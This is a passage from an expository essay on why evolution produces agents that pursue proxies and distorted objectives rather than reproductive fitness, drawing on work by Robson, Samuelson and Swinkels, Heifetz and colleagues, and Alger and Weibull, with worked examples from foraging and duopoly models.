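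The exact thresholds mean little, because Thomsen and Rasmussen ran only one simulation for each combination of costs in the contests and warn that another learning method would give different results. Their agents' feedback was also never misleading, so the model tests the speed and cost of learning but not how reliable experience is. In nature, animals do not generally inherit what their parents learned. People pass on learned behaviour by teaching and copying, although a copied habit may already be out of date.

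### Planning, and rules that adjust as they go

Planning is another way to handle change, because an agent with a model can act on a change before feeling its effects. Suppose a longer-lived bird knows the schedule on which red and yellow berries alternate. It works out the right choice each day, which uses 0.2 of a day's food. The table gives average daily scores for three types of bird, excluding the first day.

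| When the good kind changes | Always eat red | Eat yesterday's good kind | Plan from the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (red is always good) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Every ten days | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Every three days | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Every day | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| At random each day | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Whether change favours flexibility or simple rules here depends on how often the berries change and how predictably. Learning beats the fixed rule when the berries change every ten days, and planning beats both when they change every three days or every day. When the changes are random, the planner cannot predict them and comes last. The learner gets its worst result when the berries change regularly every day, because the previous day's experience then always points to the wrong berry.

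The planner also needs the right calendar. If its calendar has the berries changing every two days when they change every three, it is right only half the time and scores 0.30 after the deduction for its calculations. The learner scores 0.67 without a calendar. A planner can guard against this error by comparing its predictions with what it finds, but then it too is learning from experience and needs that experience to be reliable.

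Planning again after a change isn't always worthwhile. At the clustered ponds, recalculating after the walk became longer could have gained only 1%. Planning is more worthwhile when the old policy fails badly, as when a policy for identical ponds is used at clustered ones. It is more worthwhile still when an agent encounters a new food or danger and can judge it by an objective.

Some fixed rules let an agent adjust to change without learning or planning. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe how a player can catch a ball that is already high in the air and travelling directly towards or away from him. He keeps his eyes on the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that its angle above the horizon stays the same. If a gust of wind slows the ball, the angle begins to change and he adjusts again, without predicting where the ball will land. The rule isn't optimal, because a player using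 it misses some balls that he could have caught by running as fast as possible to the landing point, but to do that he would have to know where the ball was going to land.

Where evidence is poor but plentiful, selection can favour agents that use more of it. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, artificial agents evolved to judge the source of the information they received. Harder environments produced larger brains and strategies that gathered more information before deciding, while easier environments produced smaller brains and simple heuristics. This result counts against the idea that difficulty in itself favours simple rules. The agents that gathered more information resemble the agent in Heiner's example that waits for a second signal. Waiting is possible only if conditions stay the same long enough for that signal to arrive.

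## Which objective an evolved agent should pursue

One condition of the dominance argument is that the agent's objective is the score. A wild animal's score is its number of offspring, but animals seek food, warmth and sex for their own sake, and people often want all three without wanting a child. This may seem surprising, because natural selection might be expected to favour animals that want offspring and treat everything else, including food, as a means to having them.

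In 1992, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than maximisers of fitness (reproductive success). For example, someone eats a biscuit because they like sugar, without estimating how it will affect their number of descendants. They like sugar because ancestors who liked it left more descendants.

In a familiar environment, an organism with inherited tastes can behave as if it were maximising its expected offspring, so one reply is that executing adaptations is simply how organisms maximise offspring. But an agent that executes adaptations and one that maximises offspring will behave differently once circumstances change. If sugar becomes cheap and harmful, an agent that wants only offspring will eat less of it, while an agent that likes sugar may not.

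Tooby and Cosmides's claim is compatible with explicit optimisation of something other than offspring. A person who compares every bakery in town to find the best cake is optimising for an objective that comes from an inherited taste. The question is why evolution produced agents with objectives like these rather than agents that deliberately maximise offspring or act purely by reflex.

### The trouble with wanting only offspring

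An animal has too few offspring to learn from them which choices produce more. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. An individual that cares only about offspring tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to the worse option a third of the time. Even after trying each option ten times, it would choose wrongly about 6% of the time.

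An individual born with a preference for A always chooses correctly and has 5/3 (about 1.67) offspring on average, compared with about 1.56 for one that experiments, not counting offspring from the trials. The preference spreads because it reflects the results of many ancestors' lives rather than just one.

An agent that wanted only offspring would also need to know how everything it does affects them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, mention that children benefit when their parents have compatible immune systems. People with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other, so someone can choose a suitable partner by smell without knowing anything about immune systems.

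Genes could in principle supply such knowledge as beliefs instead of tastes, but *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) argues that this is far harder. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour the more successful taste, even if the reason for its success is complicated. To build in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body, selection would have to find the right combination among vastly more possibilities.

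A chess program can't examine every continuation to the end of the game, so it looks a few moves ahead and scores the pieces and position it expects. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares these scores to an animal's desires. A program gives a queen a high score because having one usually helps it to win, just as an animal desires food because eating usually helped its ancestors to reproduce.

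### The trouble with reflexes

Inherited experience is useful, but an animal can do better by inheriting desires than fixed actions when its environment changes quickly. In a model by Robson and Robalino, an animal divides its time among several foods, each of which it can look for in several places. If the chance of finding each food in each place never changed, selection could fix where the animal goes and how long it spends there. But if fish move from one lake to another every few years, selection is too slow to keep up. The animal can see where the fish are now, so it does better if it inherits a desire for a suitable mixture of foods and is free to decide where to get them.

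Robson and Robalino describe this as a principal-agent problem, which in economics is a situation where one party delegates decisions to another who has different information. For example, a firm's owner sets a manager's pay and leaves the daily decisions to the manager. Evolution corresponds to the owner and the individual to the manager. This is only a metaphor, because no one designs the animal's desires.

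### A desire combined with a rule of thumb

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001), an individual repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs, a problem called a two-armed bandit. Each choice brings some consumption, which leads to offspring at a certain rate. The individual's utility, the value it attaches to an outcome, matches this rate.

Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, describes the rule that the individual follows:

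1. Try the two options alternately.
2. Keep a running total of the difference between the utilities they have brought.
3. When one option's lead passes a set threshold, choose that option from then on.

Suppose one bush always provides four berries, while another provides nine or none with equal chances. Suppose also that offspring increase with the square root of the berries eaten, because extra berries help less when the animal is already full. The variable bush provides more berries on average (4.5 per visit), but its average utility is 1.5, compared with 2 for the steady bush. An animal that tried to maximise berries would therefore tend to settle on the variable bush and have fewer offspring.

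An animal that adds up utility and commits at a lead of 5 chooses the wrong bush about 8% of the time, after about nine visits to each. Waiting for a lead of 10 reduces the error rate to less than 1%, but takes about 20 visits to each bush. An animal that will make thousands of visits loses very little by running the longer trial.

Robson proves that such a rule leads to the evolutionary optimum when the individual can make a large number of choices, whatever the unknown payoffs are. The individual needs no beliefs about probabilities. It pursues its objective with a heuristic instead of predicting the result of each option. Real animals can come close to optimal performance in such problems. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits facing a two-armed bandit gave up some immediate food to find out which option was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical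 maximum.

Vromen doubts that the rule is as simple as it looks, because keeping an accurate running total over a long trial takes a lot of memory. He thinks early animals more likely stayed with an option after a satisfying result and switched after a disappointing one. This strategy requires no memory of earlier results, but an animal using it may never stop switching. If the animal is satisfied only by a utility above 2.5, it leaves the steady bush every time and the variable one half the time. With a threshold of 1.9, it settles on the steady bush permanently.

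Robson also proves the converse, that any rule optimal for all possible payoffs must behave as though it used this utility function. Vromen points out that this establishes only as-if maximisation, which an animal could achieve by innate behaviour alone.

### Combining inherited and local information

Suppose an animal must decide how much fat to store before winter, and that its expected offspring fall with the square of its distance from the best amount. Its ancestors' experience points to 10 units, while its own observations this year point to 6. If the inherited figure has an error variance of 1 and the animal's own estimate has an error variance of 4, the inherited figure deserves four times as much weight. The best choice is

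$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2$

An animal that wanted only offspring and had no access to the inherited figure would store 6. Rayo and Robson show how a desire can correct this. Let $x$ be the amount stored and $y$ the number of offspring, adjusted for quality. An animal that maximises the expected value of

$U = y - 4(x-10)^2$

will store 9.2 units, because it dislikes moving away from 10 for its own sake. It doesn't need to know that 10 suited its ancestors. Its squared error averages 0.8, compared with 4 if it used only its own estimate and 1 if it always stored the inherited amount.

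The strength of the desire depends on how reliable the two sources are relative to each other. If the animal's own estimate were as reliable as the inherited figure, the 4 in the formula would become 1, and the animal would store 8 units. If its own estimate were perfect, it should want only offspring. Rayo and Robson prove more generally that, under certain conditions, an agent that has a suitable liking for actions as well as the desire for offspring makes the best choice that the two sources together allow. Their argument doesn't depend on others reacting to what the agent wants.

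A hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic illustrates the idea. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are more dangerous in total because there are so many to cross. Large animals with fangs and claws have been dangerous for a very long time, and there is rarely a good reason to approach one. Crossing a river is often worthwhile, and whether it is safe depends on local conditions, so the hiker's own judgement is a better guide than any inherited fear.

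### When the agent misjudges what food does

Rayo and Robson's animal uses its own information correctly and lacks only the inherited information. Samuelson and Swinkels consider an agent that also misinterprets some of what it observes. In one of their examples, the agent decides whether to accept an option, such as eating food in a dangerous place. If it eats, its chance of surviving to reproduce is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it judges this chance perfectly. If it goes hungry, the chance is always 1/3, but its belief about this chance is pure noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

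An animal that wants only to survive eats whenever it thinks eating is safer than going hungry. It often turns down food that would have improved its chances, because it wrongly thinks hunger is harmless. A second kind of animal also likes eating, and values it as much as an extra 1/3 chance of survival, which is the best value in this example. The table shows how often each kind survives.

| Type of animal | Survives |
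|---|---|
| Never eats | 33.3% |
| Always eats | 50.0% |
| Wants only to survive | 50.0% |
| Wants to survive and likes eating | 52.5% |
| Wants only to survive and knows the effect of hunger | 55.6% |

The animal that likes eating does better than both the reflex and the animal that pursues the score alone. The liking makes up for less than half of the loss caused by the false beliefs, because it makes the animal more inclined to eat every time, even when it should refuse. An animal that knew the effect of hunger would do worse if it also liked eating, because it would eat however dangerous the food was and survive only 50% of the time.

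This result depends on Samuelson and Swinkels' assumption that the agent must process all its signals in the same way, so it can't learn to ignore its worthless belief about hunger while trusting what it sees of the danger. They accept that a single rule for all signals is unrealistic, but think that any real mind must process information coarsely compared with the variety of situations it meets. If the agent could interpret every signal correctly, a desire for survival alone would be best.

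The most useful desire corrects the agent's errors in close decisions rather than its average error. Suppose eating raises an animal's chance of survival by 0.1 plus half the increase the animal expects. If the animal usually expects an increase of 0.6, the true increase is 0.4, so it usually overestimates the value of eating. But when it expects eating to reduce its chance by 0.1, eating actually raises it by 0.05. The animal would wrongly refuse to eat, so it benefits from a stronger liking for food. In the usual case, the stronger liking changes nothing because the animal would eat anyway.

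Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain temptation. In another of their examples, eating is equally valuable on average whether the food is in front of the agent or must be hunted. But its value varies more for the hunt, so the agent's knowledge of the particular hunt is worth more. The best encouragement to eat is worth 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the food at hand. A liking for food worth 1/8, together with a displeasure worth 1/4 at leaving visible food uneaten, produces both amounts. Such an agent might put away a bowl of cashews to avoid the displeasure of resisting them. This looks irrational, but it follows from desires that help the agent survive.

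Fear may also be strongest where an individual cannot learn safely. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fatal snakebite and the others give no sign of danger, and a mushroom that kills two in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as likely to kill as crossing the swamp once. But someone who wrongly believes the mushroom is safe will probably fall ill and stop eating it, so their total risk of death is about 0.2%. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning, and 1,000 crossings would carry a 63% risk of death. This may be why many people fear snakes but not mushrooms.

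### Whether specialised rules could do the same work

Vromen's main objection is that Robson compares agents that have desires and choose flexibly only with agents whose actions are completely fixed. He finds no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such automata. A third kind of agent has many specialised mechanisms, each of which responds to particular circumstances. One might make the agent flee from a predator, and another might guide its choice of mate. This agent can be flexible without comparing all its options by a single objective, because different circumstances activate different mechanisms. Tooby and Cosmides defend a view of this kind, as do Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who studied take-the-best.

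Robson offers a reason why general desires might be worth the resources they require. If an animal stores the right choice for every pair of foods, it needs 45 entries for ten foods and 4,950 for 100. If it stores a value for each food and picks the higher, it needs only one entry per food. Suppose each entry takes one unit of resources and the ability to compare values takes 100. Storing pairs then takes fewer resources for up to 15 foods, and storing values takes fewer for 16 or more.

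Vromen considers this calculation arbitrary, because innate behaviour need not work through a list of pairs. He adds that comparing values takes effort every time, so counting the ability only once understates the effort an agent with desires must make.

Vromen is right about the list, since an animal could have a fixed order of preference, which needs only one entry per food. But the animal couldn't use a fixed order to judge whether a better food is worth a longer walk or a greater risk. Storing values is more useful when an animal often faces new combinations of these trade-offs. Specialised rules work better when the same few situations recur, because they save time and make mistakes in reasoning less likely. Vromen accepts that a general capacity might do better if new situations were common, but he notes that its usefulness would not prove that it evolved.

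Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, gives a reason to be cautious about any argument from usefulness. Natural selection makes small improvements to what already exists, so it can get stuck short of the best design, like the agent that stopped at the lower peak in the row of boxes. This is less of an obstacle to changing the strength of a desire than to evolving the capacity to have desires at all. As Samuelson and Swinkels point out, liking steak a little more is the sort of small change that selection can make.

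Experiments suggest that feelings guide human choices. Robson describes one in which people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy people began to avoid the losing decks before they could explain why, and their skin showed signs of an emotional reaction to those decks. People with damage to one part of the frontal lobes had no such reaction and kept choosing the losing decks even after they understood why they should avoid them. This supports the view that calculation needs feelings to guide it, but those feelings could come from either a general system of values or a collection of specialised mechanisms.

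### When a desire stops serving the score

A desire for something other than offspring is a proxy for the score, and it works only while satisfying the desire still raises the score. Sugar and fat were scarce for most of human history, so people who craved them got more of the energy they needed. Where both are cheap, the same craving leads people to eat more than is good for them. The craving has hardly changed, because cheap sugar is too recent for selection to have had much effect.

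People who know that sugar harms them still want it, and the example of winter fat shows why knowledge may not be enough. Suppose winters become milder and the best amount of fat falls from 10 units to 4. Even if the animal now knows this for certain, it will store

$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8$

because its dislike of moving away from 10 is as strong as before. Its squared error is about 23, compared with 4 for an animal that has no such desire and only the old, unreliable kind of estimate. The inherited figure would do less harm as a belief, which evidence could correct. An agent with a fixed desire can learn all the facts and still want the wrong thing.

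Effective contraception lets people satisfy a desire for sex without conceiving. Before it, that desire led to children whether or not anyone wanted them. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose while birth rates fell, as striking evidence that people give up offspring to consume more of other things. The evidence isn't conclusive, because parents with fewer children may invest more in each, and their own measure of offspring allows for quality as well as number. Culture may also have contributed to the fall in birth rates. Schulz notes that in a species like ours, a preference for what is popular or entertaining can spread even if it reduces reproductive success.

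Samuelson and Swinkels advise people to treat a strong desire as evidence about what helped their ancestors, and to ask whether the same conditions still hold. A pregnant woman may have good reason to trust a sudden distaste for some food, since researchers have found that some of the foods women avoid in pregnancy contain toxins that can reach the fetus. Someone with a full refrigerator has less reason to trust an urge to gain 20 pounds before winter. People may also reject reproduction as a goal. A couple who use contraception because they don't want children have failed only if success is measured by offspring, and they are free to measure it another way.

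## When others respond to what an agent wants

Some desires help an agent only because others know about them and change their behaviour, whereas a taste for sugar or a fear of snakes helps even if nobody else knows about it. When others respond this way, an agent may do better by wanting something other than its score, even if it understands its situation perfectly and has unlimited computing power.

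### Commitment and emotion

Suppose a house is worth 200 to the only buyer and 100 to the seller, so any price in between would suit them both. Before they bargain, the buyer signs a contract with a third party to forfeit 90 if he pays more than 120 for the house. Buying at any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, so he will refuse. A seller who knows this does better to accept 120 than to keep the house.

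The buyer gets a good price by making some of his own options worse. As on the flood plain, the dominance argument fails because someone else reacts. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such commitments in 1960. They work only if the other side knows about them and believes they will last. If the buyer could cancel the contract, he would do so as soon as the seller held out for 150, and the seller would expect this. Commitments can also prevent a sale that would benefit both sides, as happens if the seller has signed a similar contract against accepting less than 180.

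The economist Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that emotions can commit people in the same way. Suppose a thief takes goods worth 200 from a shop, and pursuing him would cost the shopkeeper 300. A shopkeeper who cares only about money lets him go, and thieves who know this keep coming. If everyone knows that she has a temper and would pursue thieves even at a loss, they stay away and she rarely has to.

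A shopkeeper's temper is useless if others can't recognise it in advance, and a calm shopkeeper would like to fake one. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) describe Frank's answer, which is that some outward signs of emotion, such as blushing after a lie, are automatic. Someone who could control these reactions might lie undetected, but would also react more slowly to predators and enemies.

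### A market in which wanting only profit is a handicap

Two firms sell the same product and make it at no cost. If they produce quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1-q_1-q_2$, and the first firm's profit, which is its score, is

$\Pi_1 = (1-q_1-q_2)\,q_1$

A firm that wants only profit and expects its rival to produce $q_2$ will produce $(1-q_2)/2$. If both firms do this, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

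Suppose the first firm visibly enjoys selling, and values each unit sold as though it brought a bonus of 1/4 on top of the price. It will produce $(1.25-q_2)/2$, which is more than before for any given output by the rival. The rival still wants only profit. It can work out that the first firm will produce a lot and that the price will be low, so it cuts its own output. The first firm produces 1/2 and the rival 1/4, at a price of 1/4. Leaving out the imaginary bonus, the first firm's profit is 1/8 (0.125) and the rival's is 1/16.

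A firm that wanted only profit would also like its rival to cut back to 1/4. But if the rival did so, the firm's most profitable output would be 3/8, not 1/2. The rival would cut back that far only if it expected the firm to produce 1/2. It knows that a profit maximiser wouldn't, so it produces more than 1/4.

The rival needs to observe only the first firm's output, not its objective. Suppose both firms start at 1/3 and take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last output, given its own objective. The first firm moves to 0.458, the rival to 0.271, the first firm to 0.490 and the rival to 0.255. They are soon very close to 1/2 and 1/4. Heifetz and colleagues use this kind of adjustment to defend their assumption that agents reach equilibrium, provided that learning is much faster than selection.

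If a bonus is profitable, other firms will acquire one through selection. When the firms have bonuses $t_1$ and $t_2$, the first firm's real profit is

$\dfrac{(1+2t_1-t_2)(1-t_1-t_2)}{9}$

and the bonus that makes this highest is $(1-t_2)/4$. Suppose the population starts with every bonus from −1/4 (a dislike of selling) to 1/2. Whatever the rival's bonus, a firm with a bonus below 0.125 earns less than one with exactly 0.125, and a firm with more than about 0.31 earns less than one with 0.31. Selection removes the types outside this range. Once they are gone, the same argument removes everything outside 0.17 to 0.22, then everything outside 0.195 to 0.207, and so on until only 1/5 is left. Heifetz and colleagues proved that payoff-monotonic selection has this result from any starting mixture that includes all the types. Their proof covers products that are imperfect substitutes, and the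 same steps work for the identical products here.

| First firm's bonus | Rival's bonus | Price | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1/5 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.124 | 0.071 |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Selection has cut each firm's profit from 0.111 to 0.080, though their customers pay less. Neither firm would gain by going back to profit maximisation on its own. Among firms with a bonus of 1/5, one that wants only profit earns 0.071, because the others produce more, knowing that it will produce less in response.

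A false belief can be as profitable as a distorted objective. A firm that believes the price starts from 1.25 instead of 1 behaves exactly like one whose objective includes the bonus, and it would lose its advantage if it corrected its belief to fit the evidence. Heifetz and colleagues suggest that this may explain the overconfidence psychologists have found in judges, doctors, engineers and entrepreneurs. But the explanation works only where others respond to a person's confidence by giving way or working harder, and the model doesn't show how often that happens.

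An owner who wants only profit can also gain the advantage by hiring a manager who wants something else. If the owner bases part of the manager's pay on sales, and the rival knows the terms, the manager will behave like the firm with the bonus.

### Why a small distortion almost always pays

Heifetz and colleagues proved in *What to Maximize if You Must* that the market is not a special case. Let $\tau$ be the strength of some distortion of an agent's objective, with zero for an agent that maximises its true payoff. The theorem has two parts, which hold for almost every game of a broad class and almost every kind of distortion:

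1. Against an opponent that maximises its true payoff, some value of $\tau$ other than zero earns the agent a higher true payoff than zero does.
2. Payoff-monotonic selection never leads to a population in which everyone maximises their true payoff.

The central step separates two effects of a small distortion. In the market, let $f$ be the first firm's real profit. Then

$\dfrac{df}{d\tau} = \dfrac{\partial \Pi_1}{\partial q_1}\dfrac{dq_1}{d\tau} + \dfrac{\partial \Pi_1}{\partial q_2}\dfrac{dq_2}{d\tau}$

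The first term is the direct effect of the firm's own change in output. It is zero at $\tau=0$ because the firm was already producing the most profitable quantity, so a small change in its output has no first-order effect on its profit. The second term is the indirect effect through the rival's output. It usually isn't zero, because the rival didn't choose its output to maximise the first firm's profit. In the market, both factors of the second term are −1/3, so the slope is 1/9.

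The table separates the two effects for bonuses of different sizes, when the rival has none.

| Bonus | Loss from producing too much | Gain from the rival's retreat | Net change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.00113 | +0.00109 |
| 0.10 | 0.0044 | 0.0133 | +0.0089 |
| 0.25 | 0.0278 | 0.0417 | +0.0139 |
| 0.50 | 0.1111 | 0.1111 | 0 |

With a bonus of 0.01, the gain is more than 25 times the loss. The loss grows with the square of the bonus and equals the gain at 0.5, so a firm that values sales that much does no better than one that wants only profit.

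Under the theorem, a distortion can raise or lower profit. If a small liking for sales raises it, a small dislike of sales lowers it. The game determines which direction raises profit and whether both firms gain. For example, suppose the distortion is a concern for the other firm's profit. If each unit one firm sells lowers the other's price by 0.25, selection leads to mild spite, with each firm giving the other's profit a weight of −1/9, and both earn slightly less than two profit maximisers would. If the products are used together, like coffee and milk, so that each unit one firm sells raises the other's price by 0.25, selection leads to mild altruism, with a weight of 1/7, and both earn slightly more.

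The proof requires that agents choose from a continuous range of actions, that payoffs change smoothly with those actions, and that each agent's equilibrium action lies inside the range rather than at its edge. If a firm is already producing as much as its factory allows, a slightly stronger liking for sales doesn't change its output. Likewise, in many games with only a few possible actions, a slight change in preferences may leave the best action unchanged. The phrase "almost every" excludes cases with no real interaction, as when two firms sell unrelated products. The theorem also assumes that agents see one another's preferences and play the resulting equilibrium, so it doesn't cover firms that simply copy whichever of them earns more.

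The agents in this theorem are still explicit optimisers, and the firm with a bonus of 1/4 benefits because its rival expects it to optimise. It maximises something other than the score, so the theorem counts against making the score an agent's objective but doesn't support choosing by rule of thumb.

### What rivals need to see

If the rival can't see the bonus, it goes on producing 1/3. The firm with a bonus of 1/4 then produces 0.458 and earns about 0.095, less than the 0.111 it would earn without the bonus, because the bonus distorts its own output without leading the rival to produce less.

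Heifetz and colleagues also considered firms that see each other's preferences in only some of their encounters and in the rest know only the population average. The table applies their formula to the two-firm market.

| Share of encounters in which firms see each other's bonus | Bonus that selection produces | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.109 |
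| None | 0 | 0.111 |

The bonus shrinks as preferences become harder to see, but it disappears only when they are completely hidden. Both firms would be better off in that case, because neither could gain by looking aggressive. Heifetz and colleagues showed that in a similar market, where each firm sees the other's bonus with a random error of limited size, the population still doesn't converge to firms that want only profit.

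Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied the opposite extreme, where nobody observes anyone else's preferences. An earlier version of the paper compared this with the case where agents in a group know one another's preferences. When preferences are known, a concern for how others are doing can displace pure self-interest, but when they are hidden, self-interest is stable in a large set of environments.

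In the same year, Ely and Yilankaya concluded in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* that when selection depends only on the success of people's actions, the population's pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs. In such an equilibrium, nobody could raise their own payoff by acting differently while the others stayed the same. When preferences are hidden, selection therefore favours people who act as if they were maximising the true payoff, whatever their motive. A firm that produced 1/3 out of respect for its founder would earn 1/9 in the market with hidden preferences, just like the profit maximisers.

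Agents can gain by faking preferences that others respond to. A firm would do best to persuade its rival that it loves selling and then choose the most profitable output. If any firm could send this message at no cost, rivals would ignore it and everyone would be back at 1/3. A distorted objective therefore helps only if what an agent wants is linked to what others see in a way that is hard to break, as with Frank's blush or a record of past behaviour. Heifetz and colleagues report that selection still leads to a distorted objective when this link is imperfect, if a false impression lowers the agent's payoff more the further it is from the truth.

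### The secret handshake

The firms that settle on a bonus of 1/5 earn 0.080 each. If they each produced 1/4, they would share a monopoly's profit and earn 0.125 each. Suppose a few newcomers can recognise one another. They produce 1/4 when they meet another newcomer and 0.4, as the residents do, when they meet a resident. The newcomers never earn less than the residents and sometimes earn more, so they spread. Robson called this strategy the secret handshake in 1990.

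An agent that doesn't care about any outcome could behave like this, because it has no reason to prefer one action to another. Such an agent can't arise in the market as described, where the only possible distortion is a bonus on sales. The conclusion that firms settle on 1/5 therefore depends on which objectives are available for selection. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed every possible preference in their 2007 paper *Evolution of Preferences*. They found that when agents can see one another's preferences, a stable population must be efficient, meaning that its members could not all do better by switching together to another behaviour, because otherwise agents using a secret handshake could invade.

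*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that many models of preference evolution rule out the handshake by restricting the available preferences, and also omit agents committed to an action whatever they believe about others.

The efficient outcome can differ from the one selection favours when preferences are hidden. In the market, efficient firms produce 1/4 each, but selection favours producing 1/3 when preferences are hidden. If agents see one another's preferences only some of the time, a population may have to produce an outcome that meets both requirements, and in some games no such outcome exists. Selection may then never reach a stable state.

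How certain agents are when they recognise each other matters more than how often they do so. Suppose everyone in a population does A and earns 1 in each encounter. Two people who both do B would each earn 2, and two who act differently would earn nothing. Some newcomers do B only when they are sure they have met each other, and otherwise do A. If they are sure in 1% of their meetings with one another, they earn 1.01 on average when they meet each other and 1 when they meet anyone else, so they can spread. Dekel and colleagues noticed this effect of rare but perfect recognition.

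Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that the effect disappears when the signal is almost uninformative, however often it appears. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of the population and give a certain sign in 51% of encounters, while everyone else gives it in 49%. Someone who sees the sign has only about a 1.04% chance of having met a newcomer. Responding with B earns at most 0.02 on average, while A earns about 0.99.

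Cheats can also exploit a handshake. In the market, an impostor who passes for a newcomer can produce 3/8 while its trusting partner produces 1/4, and earn 0.141 instead of 0.125. The deception is therefore profitable unless it costs more than about 0.016 per encounter. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), Heller and Mohlin model the ability to deceive as a costly trait that evolves alongside preferences. They find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable, and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

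### Meeting one's own kind

A concern for others can evolve even when others cannot observe it, if agents tend to meet others like themselves. Relatives inherit some of the same preferences, and people often deal with neighbours, schoolmates or members of their own religion. Let $\sigma$ be the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another of its own type because of such patterns. $\sigma$ is zero when partners meet at random.

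Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences are evolutionarily stable when they are hidden but $\sigma$ may be above zero. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the true payoff to someone who does $x$ while the partner does $y$. Their answer is an agent that maximises

$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$

with $\kappa$ equal to $\sigma$. The first part is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only in ways that one could want everyone to act. They call the weight $\kappa$ the degree of morality.

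In the two-firm market, firms with a degree of morality $\kappa$ each produce $1/(3+\kappa)$. If $\sigma$ is 1/4, a rare firm meets another of its own type a quarter of the time. Firms with a $\kappa$ of 1/4 produce about 0.308 and earn 0.118 each. A rare firm that wants only profit produces 0.342. It does well against the moral firms, but when it meets another like itself, the two overproduce. It averages 0.117 and dies out. In a population of profit maximisers, a rare firm with a $\kappa$ of 1/4 averages 0.112 while the others average 0.111, so it spreads.

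In this example, agents do not respond to what others want. The profit maximiser fails because it treats its partner's output as fixed, when that output is partly a copy of its own. A type's success depends on $(1-\sigma)\,\pi(x,y) + \sigma\,\pi(x,x)$, which is what the stable agent maximises. If the stable agent has found the action that maximises this expression, a rare newcomer can do no better.

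The firms' morality doesn't extend to their customers. As $\sigma$ rises from zero to one, each firm's output falls from 1/3 to 1/4, its share of the monopoly output, and the price rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, find a gap in the theorem. In their counterexample, two people contribute effort to a task, the greater effort counts for more, and $\sigma$ is 1/2. The moral residents each contribute 1.5 and earn 3.75. A newcomer who chooses at random between 1.45 and 1.55 earns about 3.751, because two such newcomers often contribute different amounts, and unequal efforts produce more. Akdeniz and colleagues repair the theorem by restricting which newcomers can appear.

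They also show that ordinary altruists, who add $\sigma$ times the partner's payoff to their own, can be more stable than moral agents. Both types behave identically in many games, including the two-firm market, but they differ when it is best for partners to do different things. Suppose two housemates each get a payoff of 4 if someone answers the phone, and answering reduces a housemate's own payoff by 1. If both answer, each gets 3. If only one does, that one gets 3 and the other gets 4. When one housemate is already on the way to the phone, a moral agent with a $\kappa$ of 1/2 still gets up, because nobody would answer if both stayed seated. An altruist who gives the other's payoff the same weight stays put. If altruists let whoever is nearer answer, and each is nearer half the time, they average 3.5 each, compared with 3 for two moral agents.

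Matching is a fixed feature of the environment in Alger and Weibull's model, but people also choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that models that leave out this choice are incomplete, because preferences affect who meets whom, which in turn affects which preferences survive.

Evidence from other species gives mixed support at best to the idea that hidden preferences and assortative matching explain human morality, according to Akdeniz and colleagues. If the idea were right, humans should be unusual in at least one of these respects. Humans don't live in groups of exceptionally close relatives, although they are good at recognising kin, and culture gives them further ways to sort themselves. Their morality also extends to people who are not related to them. They are better than other animals at working out what others want, so their preferences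 are probably harder to hide.

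## One general method or many specific rules across different games

The firms in the market examples always play the same game. An agent that meets many kinds of game could store a separate response for each, or it could store one objective and work out its response every time. Robson raised this question for an animal choosing alone, comparing stored pairs of foods with stored values. The question is harder when other agents are involved, because the best response then also depends on what they do.

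### Fixed actions against utility maximisers

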